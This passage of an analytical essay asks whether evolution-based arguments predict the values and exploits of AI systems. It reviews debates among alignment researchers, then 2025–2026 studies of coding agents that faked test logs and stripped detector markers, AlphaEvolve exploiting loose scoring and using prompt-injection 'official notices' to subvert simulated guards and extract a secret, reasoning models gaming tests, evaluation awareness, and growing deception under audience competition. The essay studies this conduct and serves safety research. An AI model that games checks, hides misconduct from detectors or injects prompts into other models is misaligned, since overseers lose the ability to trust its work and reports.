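The post credited the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2018 he had described a strategy he called implausible. Developers would simulate the Earth, restart the simulation until a civilisation evolved, and then show its members the real world and hand over control. Because the simulated people would run on computers, they could think much faster than we do and would soon overtake us. Christiano suggested first testing whether they seemed "nice".

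The 2022 version tried to make this less demanding by simulating only the features of human evolution that matter for values. Candidates included genes that determine the brain's architecture, the ability to learn what others think by questioning them, and pair bonds. The author thought it quite possible that fewer than 100 such features would secure half of what human values could achieve, but gave the whole plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

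The plan assumes that the process that produces values is more robust than the values themselves. Suppose there are 100 important features and the designers have a 95% chance of getting each one right. Nobody knows how much damage each mistake would do. If a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If each mistake removes only 1% of the value, the expected loss is 5%.

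Cost makes the problem worse because it encourages developers to take shortcuts. One commenter listed likely ones, such as replacing evolution with gradient descent, DNA with something simpler, and the ancestral environment with a video game. The commenter wrote that developers who took all of them would just be training a neural network to do things that seem nice. The post's author expected the plan to be uncompetitive, since rival developers might agree to pay three times the cost of ordinary training, but not a thousand times. Another commenter objected that if we would accept values as different from ours as the plan might produce, more ordinary methods would probably meet that standard too.

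A more hopeful commenter thought that basic cooperative values might arise wherever agents meet repeatedly and can all gain by cooperating. The Lausanne robots partly support this, since changing either their relatedness or the level of selection was enough to make them evolve useful signals instead of concealment. But the signaling was only a rule for switching on a light, which is far from kindness, and nobody tested whether the robots would help each other in any other way.

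Supporters of this proposal can accept that evolved agents often behave strangely and that selection causes this. But they have to reject the third step of the argument from digital evolution to AI, which treats strange behaviour as evidence about values. In their view, a robot bred for speed in a crude simulator is weak evidence about the values that would evolve in a world like our ancestors'.

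### Kindness as an accident of primate history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thinks that rerunning evolution would probably produce different results. In essays from 2007, he criticised picturing evolution as a designer with a human-like mind. *An Alien God* begins with a rabbit's legs, which seem designed for escaping foxes, and a fox's jaws, which seem designed for catching rabbits. The same process shaped both, which would be odd behaviour for a designer with a single goal. According to *Evolution as alien god*, a LessWrong summary of the idea, many people still picture evolution as a helpful spirit and so suppose that rabbits mate to propagate their species.

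In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky applied the point to human desires. Selection favoured genes according to inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of a gene that end up in later generations, including copies in relatives. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of it before the 20th century, and people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. We inherited separate desires that tended to produce descendants in the past.

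By 2022 he was using this history as a warning about AI. Human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness long after people took up farming, when a burst of new technology included contraception. An AI might likewise behave as its developers intended until its abilities had grown far beyond those it had in training.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer a guess about why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and brains are very hard to predict. But each of them had a similar brain to use as a template, so they evolved a way of imagining themselves in another person's place. The imagined feelings were not fully separate from their own, and one result was sympathy. They argue that an AI trained by gradient descent cannot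 learn to predict people in the same way, because it does not start with a human-like brain to use as a template.

They also imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might have evolved an instinct for exact kinship, treating a relative who shares 50% of their inheritance differently from one who shares 12.5%. Under Hamilton's rule, evolution favors helping when r·b − c is positive, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the receiver and c is the cost to the helper. If b is 10 and c is 1, the result is 4 for a sibling, 0.25 for a cousin and −1 for a stranger, so these aliens would help siblings and cousins but not strangers.

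Culture is another source of accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the decline of slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, and that Christianity's missionary zeal helped spread that belief. They conclude that raising an AI like a child would not be enough, because human culture worked by acting on human brains.

Some writers see the same history as a success. *Evolution Solved Alignment* points out that human intelligence hugely increased the number of humans, which counts as success by evolution's measure. It argues that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of cities built by other species, such as dinosaurs or elephants. But the absence of such ruins may only mean that no other species became that intelligent. *Biomimetic alignment*, whose author evolved neural networks in the early 1990s, asks whether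 the way animals' genes guide their brains already solves something like the alignment problem.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, gives a different reply, based on machine learning practice. Its more optimistic character says that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is often true, but the players that found the *Q\*bert* bug and rode boxes over walls were also doing what their scores rewarded.

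A small experiment can at least illustrate how evolution's results can vary between runs. One critic of evolution-based proposals suggested running a toy world twice and checking how much the inhabitants of the first run would approve of the second. Wischmann and colleagues made a similar comparison between populations of robots, though they did not measure approval. All the populations came to mark the food, but only some added a second colour. Supporters of rerunning evolution need kindness to emerge as reliably as food marking did, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it is more like the second colour and would emerge in only some runs.

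They don't need digital evolution for their conclusion, and one of their comparisons weakens its use as evidence. They write that someone who had only seen human arms might expect a robot arm to need blood. If we can learn so little about robot arms from the details of living arms, we may also learn little about language models from the details of evolved robots. This is a reason to doubt the fourth step, that AI training shares the relevant features. They also expect to find kindness more often among evolved aliens than in an AI trained on artificial tasks and human text. In their view, an evolutionary past makes human-like values more likely, provided it includes something like our social life.

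### What a genome can pass on

In 2022 Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a possible moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human history. Evolution slowly produced brains that learn, and those brains then created civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. His essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. In most species, he writes, animals learn throughout their lives, and when they die everything they learned is lost. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes those slightly. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, that comes to

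2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

steps of learning for each step of evolution.

Human culture lets some of this learning survive. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He attributes the human leap to culture preserving learning that was previously lost. Gradient training never had this bottleneck, because it directly adjusts the weights that produce the AI's behaviour and keeps them from one step to the next.

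To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, with its own objective that didn't refer to human values. The inner process would have to do billions of times as much optimisation as the outer one and run without supervision. A later commenter suggested that models that reason at great length before answering nearly meet these conditions. Such models somewhat resemble the human case, since the reasoning from one attempt normally disappears afterwards. But even 50,000 words of reasoning are far short of a billion steps, and reinforcement learning scores the attempts and adjusts the weights that produced them.

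Pope also rejects the usual lesson from contraception. He compares a Stone Age person and a modern person to separate training runs on different data, because their brains started from similar genomes but learned in different environments. He argues that the difference between them therefore doesn't show how one trained system would behave in a new environment.

Alex Turner, who developed a theory of human values with Pope, had made a related argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Researchers find it hard to locate the concept "tree" inside a trained network. Similarly, a brain has to learn a concept such as death, which probably won't form in a predictable place, so the genome can't wire that concept directly to fear. Turner concludes that the genome cannot hard-code many of our values. He and Pope think these values form during a person's life, as simple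 built-in rewards shape what the brain learns.

The relative sizes of the genome and the brain make this plausible. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that humans have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about six billion bits. If each connection needed only one bit, the genome could set about one in 17,000 of them individually.

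A small genome can still do a lot with general rules. One critic of Turner imagined a genome that stored compressed descriptions of a few trees and, once the brain had developed, connected a built-in response to whichever cell reacted to them most strongly. The critic didn't think this literally happens, but it would link the response to a learned concept without the genome having to specify the concept's location in advance.

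*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise the theory. Behaviour genetics studies how far genetic differences account for differences between people. A common estimate of heritability doubles the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If a value has a correlation of 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, the estimate is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. But a value can be heritable without being encoded in the genome. For example, a gene that made company slightly more rewarding might make sociability run in families, even though each person learned what a friend is.

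### Two replies to Pope

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Pope had required too close a match with evolution. He argued that an inner process might cause trouble if it were better than the outer one at the relevant tasks, even without a billion times the resources. He also thought AIs doing AI research, or gathering their own training data, would closely resemble the human culture that caused the original leap. Pope accepted that both could speed up progress, but expected a less abrupt change because neither would recover as much learning that had previously been wasted.

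Mowshowitz's most general point concerns evidence. Suppose human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. We would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what really happened should worry us at least a little. If H is the claim that AI will make a sudden leap and E is the human leap, then

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

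Suppose P(H) was 20% before we looked, E had a 50% chance of being true, and a smooth history would have lowered P(H) to 10%. Then learning of the leap must raise P(H) to 30%, because the two possible values must average 20%.

Pope can answer that the leap is no further evidence once we know what caused it and know that AI training lacks that cause. This is also correct, so the disagreement is about how sure we are of the cause. If Pope's explanation has a 60% chance of being right, and P(H) is 20% if it is right and 30% if it isn't, the overall probability is 24%, so human history would still be evidence, though weak.

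Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputed the explanation itself. He pointed out that animals have many ways to pass on information that their genes don't contain, including teaching, imitation and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey's cortex, about 10% of the cells respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If animals already had such a rich means of imitation, it is odd that so large an advantage went unused until humans evolved.

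Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered more as a second process of evolution, in which ideas spread between brains and compete. Its start could have depended on a chance discovery that had to be exactly right. A commenter replied that animals' channels for spreading ideas are far weaker than speech, and that imitation passes on how to do something but not why it works. Kulveit shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, but thinks we understand the event too poorly to dismiss it.

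So Pope rejects the fourth step, while Mowshowitz and Kulveit defend a weak form of it. Turner's account is also relevant to the third step, because if values come from learning within a lifetime, agents that never learn have only the responses that selection gave them.

### Natural selection or a breeder

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argued that competing AI products will meet these conditions and that selection usually favours selfish creatures.

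In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selfishness tends to follow from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents and whatever survives gets copied. AI evolves differently, they argue, because engineers plan many of the changes, borrow ideas from rival products and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Above all, people decide which systems to keep.

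Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, so even an AI that engineers produce with a genetic algorithm counts. They accept that a domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They also argue that market competition isn't necessarily blind selection. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. They acknowledge that AI has more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but point out that breeders had good results long before anyone knew about DNA. They agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if AIs began to copy themselves and compete without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral.

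By their definition, Tierra comes closest to a feral population, because no experimenter chose which programs would reproduce. It soon contained parasites and cheaters. Most of the other cases were domesticated, including the Lausanne robots, yet the unrelated robots still concealed their food. The comparison with dogs is imperfect because a breeder who sees a puppy bite can exclude it from breeding even if biting was never on the list of faults, whereas a fitness function applies only the rule someone wrote earlier. Experimenters can therefore control all reproduction without noticing which traits they are selecting.

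The philosophers also consider an AI that hides its selfishness from its developers. The idea seems circular to them, since the AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. They see no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

Ofria's programs did not need a motive to get past their breeder, so the argument is not circular for functional deception. But Ofria noticed, and his third repair worked, which supports the confidence in an attentive breeder.

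How far such a trait could spread depends on its advantage and the number of rounds of selection. Suppose that 90 of 100 systems always behave well and the other ten do so only under test, so both kinds get the same test results. If the ten have a 5% advantage per generation outside the test, the two kinds become equally common after about 45 generations, since 1.05⁴⁵ is close to 9. Developers have released far fewer generations of AI models, so the philosophers' doubt is reasonable for products on the market. That doubt is less reassuring for an evolutionary search that runs for thousands of generations without anyone examining how the evolved systems work.

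The domestication argument changes both the second step and the fourth. If it is right, selfishness comes from blind selection, and AI training need not be blind. But people controlled the selection that produced exploits such as the falling towers, so the argument gives no reason to reject what these cases show about badly written scores.

### How far the objections reach the robots

Pope's main objection does not apply to the Lausanne experiments. Each robot's genome set every weight in its network, and those weights stayed the same throughout the robot's life, so no learning was lost when it died. Selection changed the weights themselves, as gradient descent does in a language model. In this respect, the robots' evolution resembles AI training more than animal evolution does.

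The same holds for Thompson's circuit, whose genome directly set the chip's configuration. The networks that Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune bred to choose between food and poison are an exception, because what they learned during a simulated lifetime was lost when that lifetime ended. Some of them, however, alternated their choices instead of learning.

New learning also cannot explain the robots' behaviour in new surroundings, because Wischmann and colleagues moved the evolved robots unchanged into arenas with unfamiliar robots. Thompson similarly tested his circuit on new tones. Both experiments tested one finished system under new conditions, a comparison that Pope says human history cannot provide. The circuit handled the new tones well, but the robots scored worse.

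Other differences between the robots and large AI models matter more. A robot's 30 weights leave hardly any room for concepts or plans, whereas large models have billions. The robots also received very little information from their scores. Ten one-minute trials contained 12,000 time steps, and under individual selection all of them came down to whether a robot was among the 200 parents chosen from 1,000. On average that outcome carries at most

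−0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

In pretraining, a language model receives a correction after every word, and the gradient shows how each weight contributed to the error. The contrast with evolution is smaller in later reinforcement learning, when a long answer may receive only one score.

The Lausanne robots also started from random numbers and never encountered anything a person had written. A large language model is first trained on human text, which could give it a human-like bias that the robots had no way to acquire. This makes the robots a clean, though very small, test of the claim that selection alone doesn't produce human-like dispositions. The lack of human text is probably also the most important difference to account for when using the robots to make predictions about language models.

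In a more recent LessWrong discussion of a post on human values, its author argued that developers can train an AI to put people's interests ahead of its own, something natural selection would not produce. But the author thought that human text makes this harder, because a model that imitates people also picks up their wish to survive.

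## Exploits by systems trained on human writing, from 2025

If learning from human text gives language models a human-like bias, it should appear when they meet a score with a hole in it.

Evolutionary loops in which a language model writes the mutations are useful to study because they otherwise work much like earlier digital evolution. A program still scores the candidates, and the better ones still tend to have more offspring. But whereas Avida changed code at random, the model reads the parent's code and writes a changed version, which usually runs and often makes sense.

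### An archive of coding agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code to fix software. The name comes from a hypothetical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues used a test instead of a proof.

The genome was the agent's own Python code. The weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that wrote the changes, stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent at random from an archive, with odds that depended on the parent's score and how many working children it already had. The parent examined the logs of its test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system then tested the new agent on 10 software problems, on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on 200 in all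 if it ranked among the best.

Every agent that could still edit code stayed in the archive, so one that scored poorly could have successful descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and that the best open-source agent at the time scored 51%. Many of the changes were sensible, such as making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

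The improvement also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the problems with the evolved agent and 19.0% with the original. But on a second benchmark, Polyglot, switching to either of two other models reduced the gain to little more than one percentage point. These results come from very few runs because each was expensive.

The Japanese company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine with Jeff Clune's laboratory. The company's account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes two kinds of cheating. In the first, an agent wrote a log indicating that it had passed a set of software tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent carried on as if its changes worked.

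Sakana AI counts the false test logs as reward hacking, but the benchmark ran its own tests, so a false log earned no points and could lower the score by letting mistakes through. The logs weren't functional deception either, because that has to benefit the sender. The model more likely learned the habit in pretraining. In training text, a report of results usually follows a command to run tests, and a model that predicts text can write the report without running the command.

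The second kind did raise a score. The researchers asked the system to reduce the agents' false claims and rewarded it for doing so, using markers in the agents' output to detect those claims. Many of the new versions did reduce the problem, but some removed the markers instead, so the detector found nothing wrong. This resembles the evolved program that deleted the file of right answers, except that a language model wrote this change after being explicitly told not to. The researchers noticed because the archive keeps every agent's code and ancestry. They don't report how often this happened.

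In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed gains from the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. Outside users then found that some of the programs got their results because a flaw in the evaluation code let them bypass the check for correct answers. Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw.

### Loopholes in mathematical scores

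Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of them ask for a shape, set or function that scores well on a numerical measure. The user writes the scoring code, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the higher-scoring programs. These programs usually search for an answer within a time limit rather than contain one. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight.

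The researchers also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, gives an example in *math discovery at scale* (2025). They had asked AlphaEvolve for polygons in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. Their code accepted distances that matched to a high precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the corners almost on top of one another.

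This works because of the triangle inequality. For a corner a and two others, b and c, with d standing for distance,

|d(a, b) − d(a, c)| ≤ d(b, c).

If four corners lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, any other corner is equally far from all four, to within a billionth. Two such groups on opposite sides of a circle make an eight-cornered polygon that passes a check with that tolerance, even though its corners don't have the required property.

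AlphaEvolve's language model was trained on human writing, including mathematics, but this seems to have made little difference to the form of this exploit. Its solution looks much like the carbon atoms that William Punch's search piled on a single point. In both cases the score was reliable only while the points stayed apart. A mathematician would quickly recognise the polygon as a degenerate case, and a physicist would recognise the carbon as one too.

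The fixes also resembled earlier ones. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or scores that assume the worst when there is uncertainty. One problem asks for the largest sofa that can get round a corner in a corridor. A program that checked the sofa only at certain moments could miss it passing through the wall between them, just as the feet of Nick Cheney's robots sank through the floor between time steps. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), by later users of the system, likewise makes mathematicians responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

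A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad separated the score from the instructions. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n by n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is

n + 2√n − 3,

which is 45 tiles for n = 36. An easy method takes 2n − 2, or 70. The prompt asked for a program that worked for every n, but the researchers scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The one whose results Georgiev and colleagues show for other sizes did well on some and badly on others. The language model had the full instruction in plain English, but selection used only the score.

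Human text had a clearer effect on where the search began. When the best answer was a famous one, such as the bell curve, AlphaEvolve often proposed it within the first few rounds, and Tao and his colleagues had to disguise the problem to get it to try anything else. It made similar guesses for problems whose answers nobody knew. This bias is human-like in the modest sense that the search starts with the ideas a mathematician would try first, whereas Adrian Thompson's search for a circuit started with random circuits.

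### Questions that tricked another model

Georgiev and colleagues also let the evolved programs question other language models. In one puzzle, three guards stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions and then open a door. Three copies of a cheap language model played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening doors at random earns $70 on average.

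AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that logically guarantees $110. In practice it averaged only $83, because the cheap model mishandled questions about what a guard would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed in its notes to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later programs presented their questions as official notices that cancelled the guards' roles, and the last of these programs won the full $110.

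This is a simulator exploit because the simulated guards stopped following the rules that defined them. The fault had first worked against the right solution, as the dead motor did in the robot arm that swung itself round. In a second game, evolved programs phrased their questions so that another cheap model gave away a formula it was supposed to keep secret. The researchers stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers.

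The fake notice is much more recognisably human than the crowded polygon. Con artists pretend to have authority, and the method was labelled "prompt injection" in the notes, a term from human writing about attacks on language models. But the guards had also learned from human text, which may be why a false announcement worked on them. A search that changed letters at random might have found gibberish that worked equally well, or nothing. A fair comparison would test both kinds of mutation against the same guards, with the same number of attempts.

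### Exploits after reinforcement learning

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection acts on code while the language model stays the same. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights, often by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model acts as a sales assistant and can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, it must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the grader checks little more than the format.

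In a third test, a customer service assistant is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. If it leaves out the link for 50% of angry customers and 20% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 30%. Using the difference means that a model that leaves out the link at random half the time, regardless of the customer's mood, has a gaming rate of about zero.

All the leading models in the study gamed most of the tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. Several of these models are now more than a year old, so the ranking may not apply to their successors.

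To find out how reinforcement learning affects gaming, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. On average, it rose by 301% in the programming tests and by 43% in the others. The larger rise in the programming tests fits with the models' training, which included many programming problems.

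The same figures imply that much of the behaviour was there beforehand. A rate that grows by 170% started at 37% of its new level (1/2.7), and one that grows by 32% started at 76%. But pretraining wasn't the only source of that earlier behaviour, since the models in the "before" group had generally had other training too. One of them had learned from the written reasoning of models already trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the increase also came from greater ability, because the earlier models often made too little progress in the harder tests to have a chance to cheat.

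The exploits in these tests are easy to recognise because employees have done similar things, such as claiming colleagues' sales and keeping feedback forms away from angry customers. However, the researchers built each test around an exploit they had thought of and counted only that exploit, so they would have missed one like the crowded polygon. Their results are good evidence that language models will take familiar kinds of shortcut, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all exploits is familiar.

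Researchers can give a language model instructions, but they could not tell evolved creatures such as Peter Krcah's not to somersault. When researchers told a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or gave it a way to abandon an impossible task, gaming fell substantially but did not disappear. The effect of more reasoning was less clear. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at or near their highest rates with no reasoning, which suggests that exploits do not always come from deliberate planning.

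Cheating also makes a model's ability harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

An invented example shows why the choice can matter so much. Suppose a model completes 40% of 16-hour tasks properly and gets past the scorer by cheating on another 20%. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon below 16 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 60% and a horizon above 16 hours. If cheating works as well on very long tasks as on short ones, the success rate may stay above half even on the longest tasks tested, and the estimate then depends on extrapolation.

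### Awareness of being tested

A language model can write that it seems to be taking a test, unlike Charles Ofria's programs in Avida, which only responded to the numbers a test usually gave them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an OpenAI training run.

In Avida, the test deleted the faster mutants, which created pressure to respond to the test. Evaluation awareness could rise without such pressure. Training consists of a great many graded problems, so a model might come to mention grading more often even if doing so never earned it a reward. It might also put more of its reasoning into words. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that their models mentioned weaknesses in a task more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models reasoned about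 the weaknesses more or had only begun to write that reasoning down.

Awareness also differs from acting on it. Take a model that misbehaves at a rate m when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share q of tests, they will show a rate of

(1 − q) · m.

With q at 2%, the tests understate misconduct by 2%, and with q at 20.6%, by about a fifth. Ofria's first test missed the change completely. The true q might be higher, because a language model could recognise more tests than it mentions.

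The comparison is still useful for designing tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to make their tests realistic, as Ofria eventually did, although they kept some artificial ones that were easy to run. But realistic inputs were not enough in Avida, and Ofria had to measure the programs where they normally ran. The equivalent for a language model would be to check its behaviour in real use as well as in tests. Those checks would be justified whether the rise in awareness reflects concealment or talkativeness.

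### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied language models that could gain by winning over an audience, much as the unrelated robots in Lausanne gained by hiding food from their competitors. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories.

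The training method was close to selection. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by another language model voted for one. Gradient training then made the first model more likely to produce messages like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked messages about 1,024 new items for each task for false claims.

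The results of the second version were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

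Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful, but most of the absolute changes were small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to about 13, and the model won barely more contests. The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract come from Llama models trained by different methods. El and Zou averaged over three runs of the detector, which does not measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

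A short calculation shows when voting should favour false messages. Let f be the share of false messages before the vote and w the chance that a false one beats a true one. Among the winners, the share is

f + f(1 − f)(2w − 1).

It grows only if w is above one half. False claims may have made Llama's social media posts less appealing to readers, which would explain why such claims became rarer while the model won more often.

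The formula also suggests that readers' preference for false posts does not fully explain Qwen's increase in disinformation. At f = 1.66% and w = 0.6, about 2.0% of the winning posts would contain disinformation, or 20 posts in 1,024. After the simpler version of the training, which only imitated winners, the measured rate was 3.97%, or about 41 posts. Even if false posts had won every contest against true ones, they would have made up only 3.3% of the winners. The gap between 3.3% and 3.97% could be chance, but such one-sided voting is unlikely. Perhaps the readers rewarded a more vivid and specific style, and the model then invented details to produce it.

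El and Zou's examples fit this explanation. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the material wasn't in the product description. Another gave a death toll of 80 when the figure in the news story was at least 78. These are familiar faults in advertising and journalism, and the models were trained on plenty of both. A model could reproduce these faults without representing a reader's false belief.

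El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real readers, but it does not show that the false claims were the reason.

The robots that followed a misleading light lost points, so selection weakened their attraction to it. The simulated readers lost nothing from a bad purchase and never learned from one, so nothing made them more suspicious. Real customers can return a product and warn others. Deception might therefore be less rewarding in a real market than in this experiment, at least where buyers can find out that a claim was false, which is easier for claims about a watch case than for claims about a politician's record.

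### Telling a model that a hack is allowed

Familiar exploits don't show that a model has familiar motives. It would be better evidence if changing one kind of behaviour also changed others in a pattern people would recognise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding language models for some hacks made them behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking had led to wider misconduct, and that presenting the hack as permitted reduced that misconduct.

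Researchers call this kind of intervention inoculation prompting. The model can take the same action for the same reward, and only the description changes. If the description alters what else the model learns, the reward cannot be the whole explanation. In human writing, people who cheat at one thing often turn out to be dishonest in others, unlike people who bend a rule with permission. A network that had absorbed this pattern might generalise its own behaviour in the same way. That would be a human-like bias, which nothing in Avida or the Lausanne arena could have produced, since the robots had no way to represent permission.

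A more cautious reading is that the model learns a conditional rule, such as misbehaving only when a prompt resembles the ones from training. The words would then work as a trigger, and their meaning might matter little. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its full title that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". A model with such a trigger would look well behaved in any test that lacked it, much as Ofria's programs looked slow in his first test.
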